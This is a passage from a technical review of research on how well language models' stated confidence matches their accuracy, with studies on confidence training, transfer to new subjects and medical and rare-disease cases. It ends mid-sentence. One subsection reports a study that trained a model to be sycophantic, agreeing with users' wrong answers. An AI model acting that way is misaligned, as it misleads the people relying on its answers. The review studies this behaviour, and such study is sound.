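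Even a score of 0.75 doesn't show that a model distinguishes firm claims from shaky ones. By the paper's formula, a model that worded every claim with the same middling decisiveness of 0.5 would get that score. The score also doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so a model that recommends the same wrong checklist in all 20 replies gets full marks for recommending it without a hedge. People preferred the replies produced with the longer instructions in 83% of comparisons, but a reply can be pleasant to read and still hedge in the wrong places.

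### Stakes, suggestions and haste

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty that the prompt described for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose, the average stated confidence hardly changed, and stated confidence ranked answers about as well as before. A probability should stay the same, because a larger penalty doesn't make a mistake more likely.

The models' decisions were the problem, because they failed to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. For example, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 19, answering is the better choice only above 95% confidence. This is consistent with Kumaran's finding, because a model can abstain more often when it is less confident without raising its confidence threshold when the penalty for errors increases. The crew therefore has to set its own threshold, and shouldn't assume that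 the model would have declined to answer if the risk were too high. A report of smoke in the cockpit also conveys the stakes much more vividly than a penalty in a scoring rule, and might affect a model differently.

People in a hurry often name the answer they suspect and ask whether it's right. Kim and Kang tested how confidently their small models rate supplied answers, without telling them where the answers came from. On average, a correct answer got only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs the correct answer got less. The wording of an answer could affect confidence more than its correctness did. On trivia questions, a correct answer in its standard form got 11.4 points more than the same answer under another accepted name. A clinician who types an older name for a rare disease might therefore see lower confidence for the same diagnosis.

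Kim and Kang also cite an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which a chat model stated higher confidence in its own answer than in an identical answer that the prompt attributed to the user. A model's confidence in a diagnosis can therefore depend on who proposed it. A user who insists on an answer, or who has authority, such as a captain, may have a different effect from one who only suggests it. A clinician can avoid some of these problems by describing the findings and asking for a diagnosis before mentioning a suspicion.

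Messages typed in a hurry will also differ from the tidy prompts in these experiments. An assistant's developer can partly address this by automatically adding the same tested request for confidence to every message, however it is worded. Someone using an ordinary assistant can ask again in another format, such as whether the model would answer or pass if a wrong answer lost two points and a right answer gained one. If the model passes after stating 95% confidence, the user should disregard the 95%. If it answers, the user has learned little, because a model can be equally overconfident in both formats.

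## Tests on unfamiliar subjects, before and after confidence training

A crew that relies on a model's confidence in an unprecedented emergency assumes that this confidence is as accurate there as on other questions. Researchers can test that assumption by checking or training a model's confidence on one subject and measuring it on another, using subjects where they know all the answers. Training on one subject usually makes a model less overconfident on others too. Its confidence on those subjects may or may not also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, depending on the model and on how different the subjects are.

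### Three ways to train confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many replies, each reply gets a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. A reward for right answers alone doesn't favour calibration, so developers can add a penalty based on a scoring rule. One common reward, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use in their experiments, is

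*z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the penalty from the Brier score.

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*², so the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

This is highest when *c* equals *p*. If the answer is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 95% earns 0.24 and stating 100% earns 0.20. Because of the *p*² term, better answers still earn more. Without the point for right answers, a model could earn the maximum by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

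The calculation applies only to questions where the model receives the reward, so it gives no reason to expect honest confidence on a subject that never came up in training.

Another approach is to measure accuracy first. Developers ask the model each training question many times, calculate the share of right answers and fine-tune the model to predict that share. This also requires questions with known answers. Without known answers, developers can instead train a predictor of how often a second reply would match the first.

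### What trained confidence follows on new topics

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn from training on their own accuracy. They used ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and three collections of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions on academic subjects), MedMCQA (about 121,000 medical questions) and 120,000 arithmetic problems they generated. Versions with four and ten options brought the total to five datasets. They kept whole topics out of the training, such as history and philosophy in MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology and skin diseases in MedMCQA.

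Each model had to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the correct option. Before training, the models stated this prediction as a percentage, and on the held-out topics it had almost no correlation with the actual probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73.

Part of this jump may come from a change in the measurement. Yax and colleagues asked the models for a number before training, but afterward read the prediction from a probe, which they had trained together with small changes to the network. The untrained models also received the questions as plain text, without the chat format normally used with tuned models, which may have made their stated numbers less accurate. The result shows that training can extract much more information about accuracy than these models state when asked, but not that their stated confidence would improve as much.

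To find out what the trained confidence was based on, Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy and with output consistency. They calculated consistency from the probabilities *q* that the model gave to the *M* options:

output consistency = 1 − *H*/ln *M*, where *H* = −Σ *q* ln *q*.

*H* is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it is equally likely to pick any of them. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so a model can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. In the invented example below, a model answers three questions with four options each.

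| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Right option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | B | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | C | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 20%, 40%, 30%, 10% | B | 0.40 | 0.08 |

If a model's confidence depends on how consistently it gives the same answer, it will be equally high for the first two questions, even though the model is almost always right on the first and almost always wrong on the second. The second question could describe a patient whose rare disease looks like a common infection. If the model names the infection nearly every time, it will state high confidence in the wrong diagnosis.

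On the held-out topics in MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than it followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When this model consistently chose a wrong option, its trained confidence was often far too high.

In arithmetic, the same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the held-out topic, multiplication by a one-digit number, was very close to the training problems, which included one-digit addition and multiplication by larger numbers. When Yax and colleagues gave academic and medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, confidence again followed consistency.

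The same pattern appeared among individual questions. The less a test question resembled the training questions, the closer the confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy. The correlation was moderate, at 0.49. It nearly disappeared when the probe read from the middle of the network, because confidence then followed consistency almost everywhere.

The models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later and, outside arithmetic, only for the topics they trained on. Yax and colleagues compare this later skill to that of an outside observer, who learns which topics a model is bad at by watching it fail. A model can't learn this way about a double failure that has never happened.

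Consistency can still be a good substitute for accuracy if firm answers are usually right. If a model gives 100 answers as firmly as in the first two rows of the table and 90 are right, a confidence of about 90% is well calibrated. In a class of rare cases where only 40 of 100 such answers are right, the same confidence is 50 points too high, even though the probabilities the model gives to the options look the same.

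The models in this experiment answered without reasoning, and all were small. Larger models that reason may have better information about their own errors.

### From mathematics to science and trivia

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained the confidence a model actually states, and tested it on subjects much further from the training problems, which were all mathematical. Their two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The training rewards the first for matching the model's success rate across attempts at the problem, and the second for matching whether the particular answer is right.

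Finlay and colleagues then tested the late number on new mathematics problems and three other sets of questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (ordinary trivia), and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models hardly ever get right). The arrows run from the value before confidence training to the value after.

| Test set | Parameters | Right after training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
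| Mathematics | 7 billion | 78% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
| Mathematics | 30 billion | 82% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 7 billion | 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| GPQA | 30 billion | 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| TriviaQA | 30 billion | 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |
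| SimpleQA | 30 billion | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved in every row. The most encouraging result is the larger model's AUROC on trivia, which rose from 0.597 to 0.857 even though its confidence training used only mathematics. This is good evidence that some of what a model learns about its own errors can apply to a different subject.

The smaller model's result on GPQA is much less useful. Its ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.585, so training lowered its stated confidence on science questions without improving how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues also trained this model with four other confidence rewards, and the highest AUROC among them on GPQA was 0.622.

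Training greatly reduced the smaller model's overconfidence on SimpleQA, but did not eliminate it. After training, the model still stated an average confidence of at least 25%, although only about 5% of its answers were correct.

On the unfamiliar sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by about 5 points on average between its two statements when its answer was right, and fell by about 4 when it was wrong. A user who saw a small drop in a single case would learn little from it. Stating confidence twice might help a user if the number fell sharply whenever the reasoning went wrong.

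Science and trivia are very different from mathematics, but the tests in all three subjects use short, clear questions with one known answer, unlike a crew's question about conflicting checklists.

### Confidence from agreement

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, trained confidence without known answers. Nine open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters answered practice questions two or more times. A simple classifier learned to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answers to the same question would match. Zollo and colleagues then adjusted the classifier on separate practice questions, so that a score of 80% corresponded to a match about 80% of the time. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but hundreds of matches are enough to fit the score. After this training, the model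 has to answer each new question only once.

The result is a separate score, which doesn't change the confidence the model states. In tests on familiar subjects, a version that used only the text of the question and reply worked about as well, so a developer could build such a score for a commercial model.

The table shows the ECE when the practice and test questions came from different sources. Zollo and colleagues tried ten prompts for stated confidence and used the best one, so the comparison isn't unfair to that method.

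| Change between practice and test | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the mathematics problems | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| One mathematics set to another | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| One science or trivia set to another | 0.398 | 0.290 | 0.157 |
| Average | 0.236 | 0.175 | 0.110 |

The agreement method did best in every row, but the training and test data differed only slightly in each. Nobody trained the classifier on mathematics and tested it on medicine, for example. Even a small difference could spoil a simpler correction. When Zollo and colleagues used agreement to recalibrate token probabilities on one mathematics set, the ECE on the other set was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 with no correction.

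The method may carry over to unfamiliar subjects because it predicts whether a model's answers will agree with each other. Yax and colleagues found that output consistency was the signal that still worked far from the training data. Because the method predicts agreement rather than correctness, it can miss mistakes that a model repeats.

Zollo and colleagues split the possible error into two parts: the gap between the score and the true rate of agreement, and the gap between agreement and accuracy. More practice questions shrink the first gap but not the second. If a model agrees with itself on 90% of attempts at a kind of case but is right on only 40%, a score that perfectly predicted agreement would be 50 percentage points too high.

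### Keeping the doubt a model had early on

Calibration can also get worse during fine-tuning for accuracy. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's token probabilities were often best calibrated early in fine-tuning. After that, calibration got worse and accuracy hardly improved. The paper's method saves the early version of the model and penalises the final version for moving too far from the early probabilities.

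Researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy school science questions and tested it on three other multiple-choice sets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 18.3% to 9.3% on harder questions from the same collection, from 6.7% to 2.5% on another science set, and from 25.4% to 12.5% on common-sense questions.

These sets are even closer to the training questions than those in *CALIBER*, since two of the three are also about science and all offer a list of options. Yet the error on the common-sense questions was about seven times the 1.7% error on new questions of the kind used in training. The method halved the increase in error caused by the change of subject. Because ECE doesn't measure discrimination, this improvement could come from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

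### Training that taught the wrong lesson

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a failed, preregistered attempt to train Google's Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set the confidence it was trained to state for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Despite the paper's title, this is training on measured accuracy rather than self-consistency, because counting correct answers requires an answer key.

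Under the plan, the model was trained only on questions where its most common reply was right, so that it would not learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including all those the model had always got wrong. Nearly all the remaining examples had high confidence, so the model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question. Its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

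In a second run, not part of the preregistered plan, the model trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, but only from 0.535 to 0.616 on MMLU exam questions, which it had not trained on. The model now stated either 5% or 95% confidence on nearly every trivia question. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was about 18 points too extreme.

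Rewards can fail for a similar reason, because they affect only the confidence levels a model states during training. Before training, the three open models that Wang and colleagues examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems.

Suppose an answer is right 40% of the time, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the push toward stating 40% is how often the model states it multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Counting only the confidence part of the reward, this is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. If the model stated both numbers equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong. A model that almost never expresses doubt therefore learns very slowly to express it.

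Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using the reward described at the start of this section. In a second version, they first fine-tuned the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

| | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | Brier score, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
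| Before training | 34% | 47% | 0.452 |
| Reward only | 14% | 31% | 0.311 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward | 9% | 18% | 0.232 |

The reward alone made the model's stated confidence on other subjects more accurate, but its Brier score was still worse than 0.25, the score a model would get by always stating 50%. The extra fine-tuning brought the score slightly below 0.25 and made the model's average confidence follow the difficulty of the question set more closely. Across the eight sets outside mathematics, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

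On other subjects, fine-tuning without the reward improved the ECE from 47% to 25% but worsened the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

### Phrases from one question set to another

A company could count how often answers marked "fairly certain" are right and tell its users the percentage. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a percentage still holds on other questions. The study used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on seven question sets that included medicine, law and school mathematics. In one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o was right in 20 of the 31 answers where it used "fairly certain", so the phrase meant 65% accuracy on that set.

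On average, translating the phrases into numbers by their measured meanings gave an ECE of 8% on new questions from the same set. On sets about other subjects, the ECE was 18%, no better than the 17% for the unadjusted numbers that the models stated directly.

The order of the phrases also varied between question sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. If the order had stayed the same, the phrases would still be useful, because "quite sure" would always mean more than "probably". Some of the disorder is due to chance, because the analysis included phrases that a model had used as few as ten times. But the average was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues required at least 100 uses.

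Answers given with the same phrase also tended to be right more often on question sets where the model was more accurate overall. This is the hard-easy effect, with confidence stated in words rather than numbers. A clinician who learns from common cases what an assistant means by "fairly certain" will probably trust the phrase too much on harder ones.

Calibration changed less in the stronger models. When the question set changed, GPT-4o's ECE rose only from 8.6% to 11.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's rose from 10.6% to 24.8%. The order of the phrases was less stable even in the best models, with a rank correlation of 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Qwen2.5-32B.

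### Does calibration collapse?

Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) found almost no effect on calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users even when they are wrong. The model gained a point for accepting a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost one for contradicting it, and got a bonus for sounding certain. On 1,000 MMLU questions, its ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). After a correction fitted to 200 marked questions, the sycophantic model had a lower ECE than the original model with the same correction (0.042 against 0.060).

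This doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless. Sahoo measured token probabilities on ordinary exam questions, without a user who proposed a wrong answer.

The comparison in the section on question sets gives a more useful definition of collapse. A model's confidence has failed as a probability if its Brier score is worse than it would get by always stating its average accuracy. This is a demanding standard, because the average is unknown until someone has marked answers from the new subject. The table applies this standard to the models in *CALIBER* after confidence training.

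| Unfamiliar set | Parameters | Brier score | Score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 7 billion | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| GPQA | 30 billion | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| TriviaQA | 30 billion | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| SimpleQA | 30 billion | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Both models' confidence was less well calibrated on trivia than on mathematics, but still clearly useful. On the science questions, only the larger model's confidence was clearly useful. On SimpleQA, both models' confidence was badly calibrated, although it was still somewhat higher for their few right answers than for their wrong ones. "Collapse" is a fair word for the calibration on SimpleQA, but too strong for the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

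Training that rewarded only right answers sometimes eliminated discrimination. Finlay and colleagues found that it reduced the larger model's AUROC on trivia from 0.597 to 0.509, about chance level, so the model's confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of training only slightly reduced Qwen3-8B's AUROC on other subjects, from 0.657 to 0.642. The effect evidently depends on the model or on details of the training.

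No model in these training experiments had more than 30 billion parameters, so current commercial assistants may do considerably better on unfamiliar subjects. The better transfer of the 30-billion-parameter model and the steadier phrases of GPT-4o both suggest this. Size may not help as much with errors that a model repeats, since Tan and colleagues found them about as common in the larger models they tested as in the smaller ones.

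## Tests on medical cases, common and rare

On medical exam questions, the confidence stated by the best commercial models of 2025 is fairly close to their accuracy. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model in a second prompt to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 88.6% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060, and GPT-5 was right 91.1% of the time, with an ECE of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was right 90.4% of the time but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. The questions came from a public collection, MedMCQA, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

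Averaged over the models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. These specialties had the highest and lowest accuracy, respectively, which fits the hard-easy effect. But some of the spread between specialties is probably noise, because each figure is based on 100 questions. In a sample of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of at least 0.02 on average.

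### The same models on harder cases

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal language models on 94 quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Each case had images, a line or two of patient history and five possible answers. The people who took the quizzes online, mainly radiologists and trainees, typically got 59% right. Three of the models also appear in the study by Boie and colleagues.

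| Model | Right, exam questions | ECE, exam questions | Right, ultrasound | ECE, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.063 | 67% | 0.176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 0.060 | 49% | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.127 | 44% | 0.468 |

The ECE was three to six times as high on the ultrasound cases as on the exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence was off by about 6 points on the exam questions and by 34 on the ultrasound cases, so a hospital that had checked it only on exam questions would have underestimated the error. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the ultrasound cases included images and the two studies used different prompts.

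Stated confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones for GPT-5 (AUROC 0.72) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.71). For Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model at 74%, stated confidence was close to useless (0.53). Han and colleagues also ran every case 20 times. The share of runs that gave the most common answer had an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, 0.74 for GPT-5 and 0.67 for Claude.

Their preferred measure multiplies this share by the average confidence stated for that answer. If 12 of 20 runs agree, with an average stated confidence of 80%, the result is 48%. This measure had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, but the gain over agreement alone was small, and Han and colleagues devised it after seeing the data. It also had a lower ECE than stated confidence in every model. The product can never exceed the stated confidence, so it automatically reduces overconfidence, which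 makes the lower ECE less impressive. Twenty runs of GPT-5 took half an hour per case, though a hospital could run them in parallel.

GPT-4o was underconfident in an earlier test. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models, most of them from 2024 or before. Their 1,965 questions were 655 licensing exam questions and two rewordings of each, so they were not all independent. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and stated an average confidence of 63%. On the ultrasound cases, it was right 44% of the time and must have stated about 90% on average to reach its ECE. The difference may come from how the models were asked for their confidence, since Omar and colleagues had them divide 100% among four options.

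All 12 models in that test had almost the same confidence in every answer, averaging 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o best distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with averages of 64.4% and 59.0%, but its confidence varied so widely that this gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.6. The smallest model, Qwen2-7B, was more confident when it was wrong.

### Confidence that hardly varies

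In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 questions of the sort patients ask, based on 200 real radiology reports, and put them to GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model marked the answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of the marks. Of the 146 answers with clinically significant misinformation, the most serious kind of error, 129 (88%) came with a confidence of 8 out of 10 or more.

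This figure mostly reflects how rarely the models stated a confidence below 8. Based on the published rates, GPT-4o mini and Grok gave at least 8 for over 99% of their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for about 97%, and the remaining 3% contained 10 of its 26 serious errors. A confidence below 8 from Claude was therefore a strong warning, but a reader who relied on it would have missed the other 16 serious errors.

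MedGemma, Google's open medical model, is an even more extreme case. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) had the 27-billion-parameter version classify images of bowel tissue. The model stated the same confidence for 96% of them, and its AUROC was 0.50 on one set of images and 0.53 on another.

High confidence is especially misleading when the right answer isn't available. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found that models had trouble adjusting their confidence and recognising questions they couldn't answer from the information given. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis with GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5, argues that these are separate abilities. A model might rank its answers well and still fail to notice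 that every option is wrong.

*Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph* tested models on questions about fluid therapy around surgery. Adding a "Don't Know" option raised the share of abstentions from 2.7% to 20%. This shows that models decline more often when given the option, but not that they decline on the questions they would have got wrong.

### Two thousand patients with rare diseases

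Exam questions poorly represent the clinician's patient in the first section, whose disease most doctors see once in a career. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *One Score, Two Decisions*, using 2,000 records from a collection of 10,374 real patients with confirmed genetic diseases. Each record lists the patient's findings in standard terms, such as "seizures" or "short stature". The models received only this list and returned up to five ranked diagnoses, with a confidence for each.

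The researchers then grouped the patients by how common their disease is. They called a disease *ultra-rare* if it affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 people. The "less rare" diseases affect at least that many, but are still rare by ordinary standards. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right.

| Model | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Seven small open models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 33–41% | 1.4–4.6% |
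| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Five medical models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |

Most of the small models date from 2024 or early 2025, while DeepSeek-V4 is from 2026 and far larger. The scores overstate the benefit of reasoning, because with reasoning on, the model returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the other 90 were harder. On cases answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 points.

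The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the largest of the small models, fell even within the ultra-rare group, from 18.2% for patients whose disease affects one to nine people in a million to 0.4% for those with a rarer disease.

The model's stated confidence didn't fall as much as its accuracy. The ECE rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence dropped only from about 83% to 77% while its accuracy dropped from 41% to 4%. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well on ultra-rare cases, with an AUROC of 0.90. But that AUROC is based on only about 40 right answers, and smaller models did worse, with 0.78 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.51, about chance, for Llama-3.1-8B.

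Token probability behaved very differently. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* proposes it as a remedy for overconfidence, and it worked well for the same 32-billion-parameter model on the less rare diseases (AUROC 0.79). On the ultra-rare ones its AUROC was 0.36, which means that wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than correct ones. Jiang and colleagues don't test why. One possible reason is that the name of a well-known disease is easier to predict than the name of an obscure one, which would give a familiar wrong answer a higher probability than an obscure correct one.

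### How a ranking can outlast the numbers

Confidence can be this wrong and still rank answers well because AUROC compares the confidence given to right answers with that given to wrong ones, and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Suppose a model states either 90% or 60% confidence. In common and rare cases alike, it states 90% for 80% of its right answers and for 20% of its wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases of each kind if the model is right on 40% of the common ones and 4% of the rare ones.

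| | Common cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given with 90%, right / total | 320 / 440 | 32 / 224 |
| Share right at 90% | 73% | 14% |
| Answers given with 60%, right / total | 80 / 560 | 8 / 776 |
| Share right at 60% | 14% | 1% |
| ECE | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In both columns, an answer given with 90% confidence is much more likely to be right than one given with 60%. But an answer given with 90% confidence on a rare case is no more likely to be right than one given with 60% on a common case.

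The arithmetic is easier with odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A stated 90% accompanies 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by four. For common cases, the odds rise from 400:600 to 1,600:600, or a 73% chance of being right. For rare cases, the odds rise by the same factor but start much lower, going from 40:960 to 160:960, or 14%.

A hospital could use this to correct the model's stated confidence if it knew the model's accuracy on rare cases and the fourfold factor held for them too. It would also need to know that the patient has a rare disease before the clinician has made a diagnosis.

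### A ceiling on selective prediction

Jiang and colleagues show that selective prediction cannot make a model that is right too rarely useful, even when the model ranks its answers well.

Suppose a model is right on a share *p* of *N* cases, and the system passes on its answers for a share *c* of them. At most *pN* of those *cN* answers can be right, so their accuracy is at most *p*/*c* (and never more than 100%).

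Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right on 4.3% of the ultra-rare cases, or 43 in 1,000. Even if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, a system that gave only the 100 most confident answers (*c* = 10%) would be right on 43 and wrong on 57. With the same ranking, it could answer at most 8.6% of cases at 50% accuracy and at most 4.5% at 95% accuracy. Recalibration can't raise these limits because it doesn't change any answers, and neither can conformal prediction when it selects among the same answers.

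The last column below gives the models' accuracy on the 10% of ultra-rare cases where they stated the highest confidence. These figures come from the differences the paper reports between the models and another program.

| Model | Right on all ultra-rare cases | Ceiling at 10% coverage | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 46% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.2% | 42% | 28.0% |
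| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.3% | 43% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.8% | 100% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning | 18.6% | 100% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 22.4% | 100% | 78.6% |

The results for DeepSeek-V4 are the best evidence here for trusting stated confidence. On diseases that affect fewer than 10 people in a million, only about one in five of the model's answers were right, compared with about three in four of its most confident answers.

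But these figures overstate the models' performance. The models used only a few different confidence values, so many cases tied at the cutoff, and the calculation counts the right answers among the ties first. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave its highest confidence to 140 cases and was right on only 16% of them. With ties broken at random, only one of the three DeepSeek versions still reached 50%.

A high accuracy ceiling doesn't show that a model's confidence is reliable, though a low one is enough to rule the model out. At 2 to 3% coverage, Llama-3.1-8B had a ceiling of 100% but an accuracy of 11%. The ceiling also depends on what counts as success. If the right disease only has to be among the five listed, Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeds on 7.3% of ultra-rare cases, and its ceiling at 10% coverage rises to 73%.

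### Is the diagnosis right, or is it even on the list?

The ultra-rare cases are hard, but some can be diagnosed from the findings alone. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple program that compares a patient's findings with a profile of each of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to unusual findings. It was right on 25.6% of the ultra-rare cases, slightly more than the best language model.

The program's own score was a poor measure of confidence. A patient with many recorded findings gets high scores for many diseases, so a high top score may only reflect a long record. Jiang and colleagues therefore used the gap between the two highest scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes any amount that the patient's record adds equally to both. The program was right in 81% of cases in the tenth with the widest gaps, compared with 46% in the tenth with the highest top scores.

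But the part that cancels out can be useful when the correct disease isn't in the catalogue. Every candidate may then fit badly, and the gap between the best two won't show it. The patient records were no test of this, because the catalogue always contained the diagnosis. In a search task with scientific abstracts, the gap was better than the top score at predicting whether the first result was right, but worse at predicting whether any relevant abstract was available. These two questions are the "decisions" in the paper's title, and when a language model states only that it is "95% sure", a reader can't tell which of them the figure answers.

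The gap also favours patients with long records. None of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings qualified as a confident case, although the program was right on 19% of them, not much below its 24% for patients with 8 to 11 findings. Patients at their first visit, when a doctor might most want help, would therefore almost never get a confident answer.

### Why a thousand cases can count as three hundred

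Before a hospital acts on the most confident answers, it would want to know that their error rate stays below some limit. Jiang and colleagues calculated how many cases they would need to establish this for their comparison program, which is not a language model. To guarantee an error rate of at most 20%, with a 10% risk that the guarantee is wrong, they would need about 2,660 answered cases. If the program answers only 10% of cases, that requires 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, but the entire collection has 4,780.

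So many cases are needed because the program's error rate on them was 19%, just below the 20% limit. Halving the gap between the error rate and the limit quadruples the number of cases required. Telling 19% from 20% therefore takes thousands of cases, while a limit of 30% would take only about 50.

Even 2,660 cases is too few, because that figure is correct only if the cases are independent. Patients with the same disease have similar findings and the same profile in the catalogue, so the program tends to get them all right or all wrong. If it correctly diagnoses 100 patients with one disease, the hospital has learned a lot about how well it diagnoses that disease, but little about how well it diagnoses others.

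Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 if patients with the same disease are no more alike than any others and 1 if the program is always right or always wrong on all of them. Here it was 0.55. With an average of *m* patients per disease, the sample is worth fewer independent cases by a factor of about

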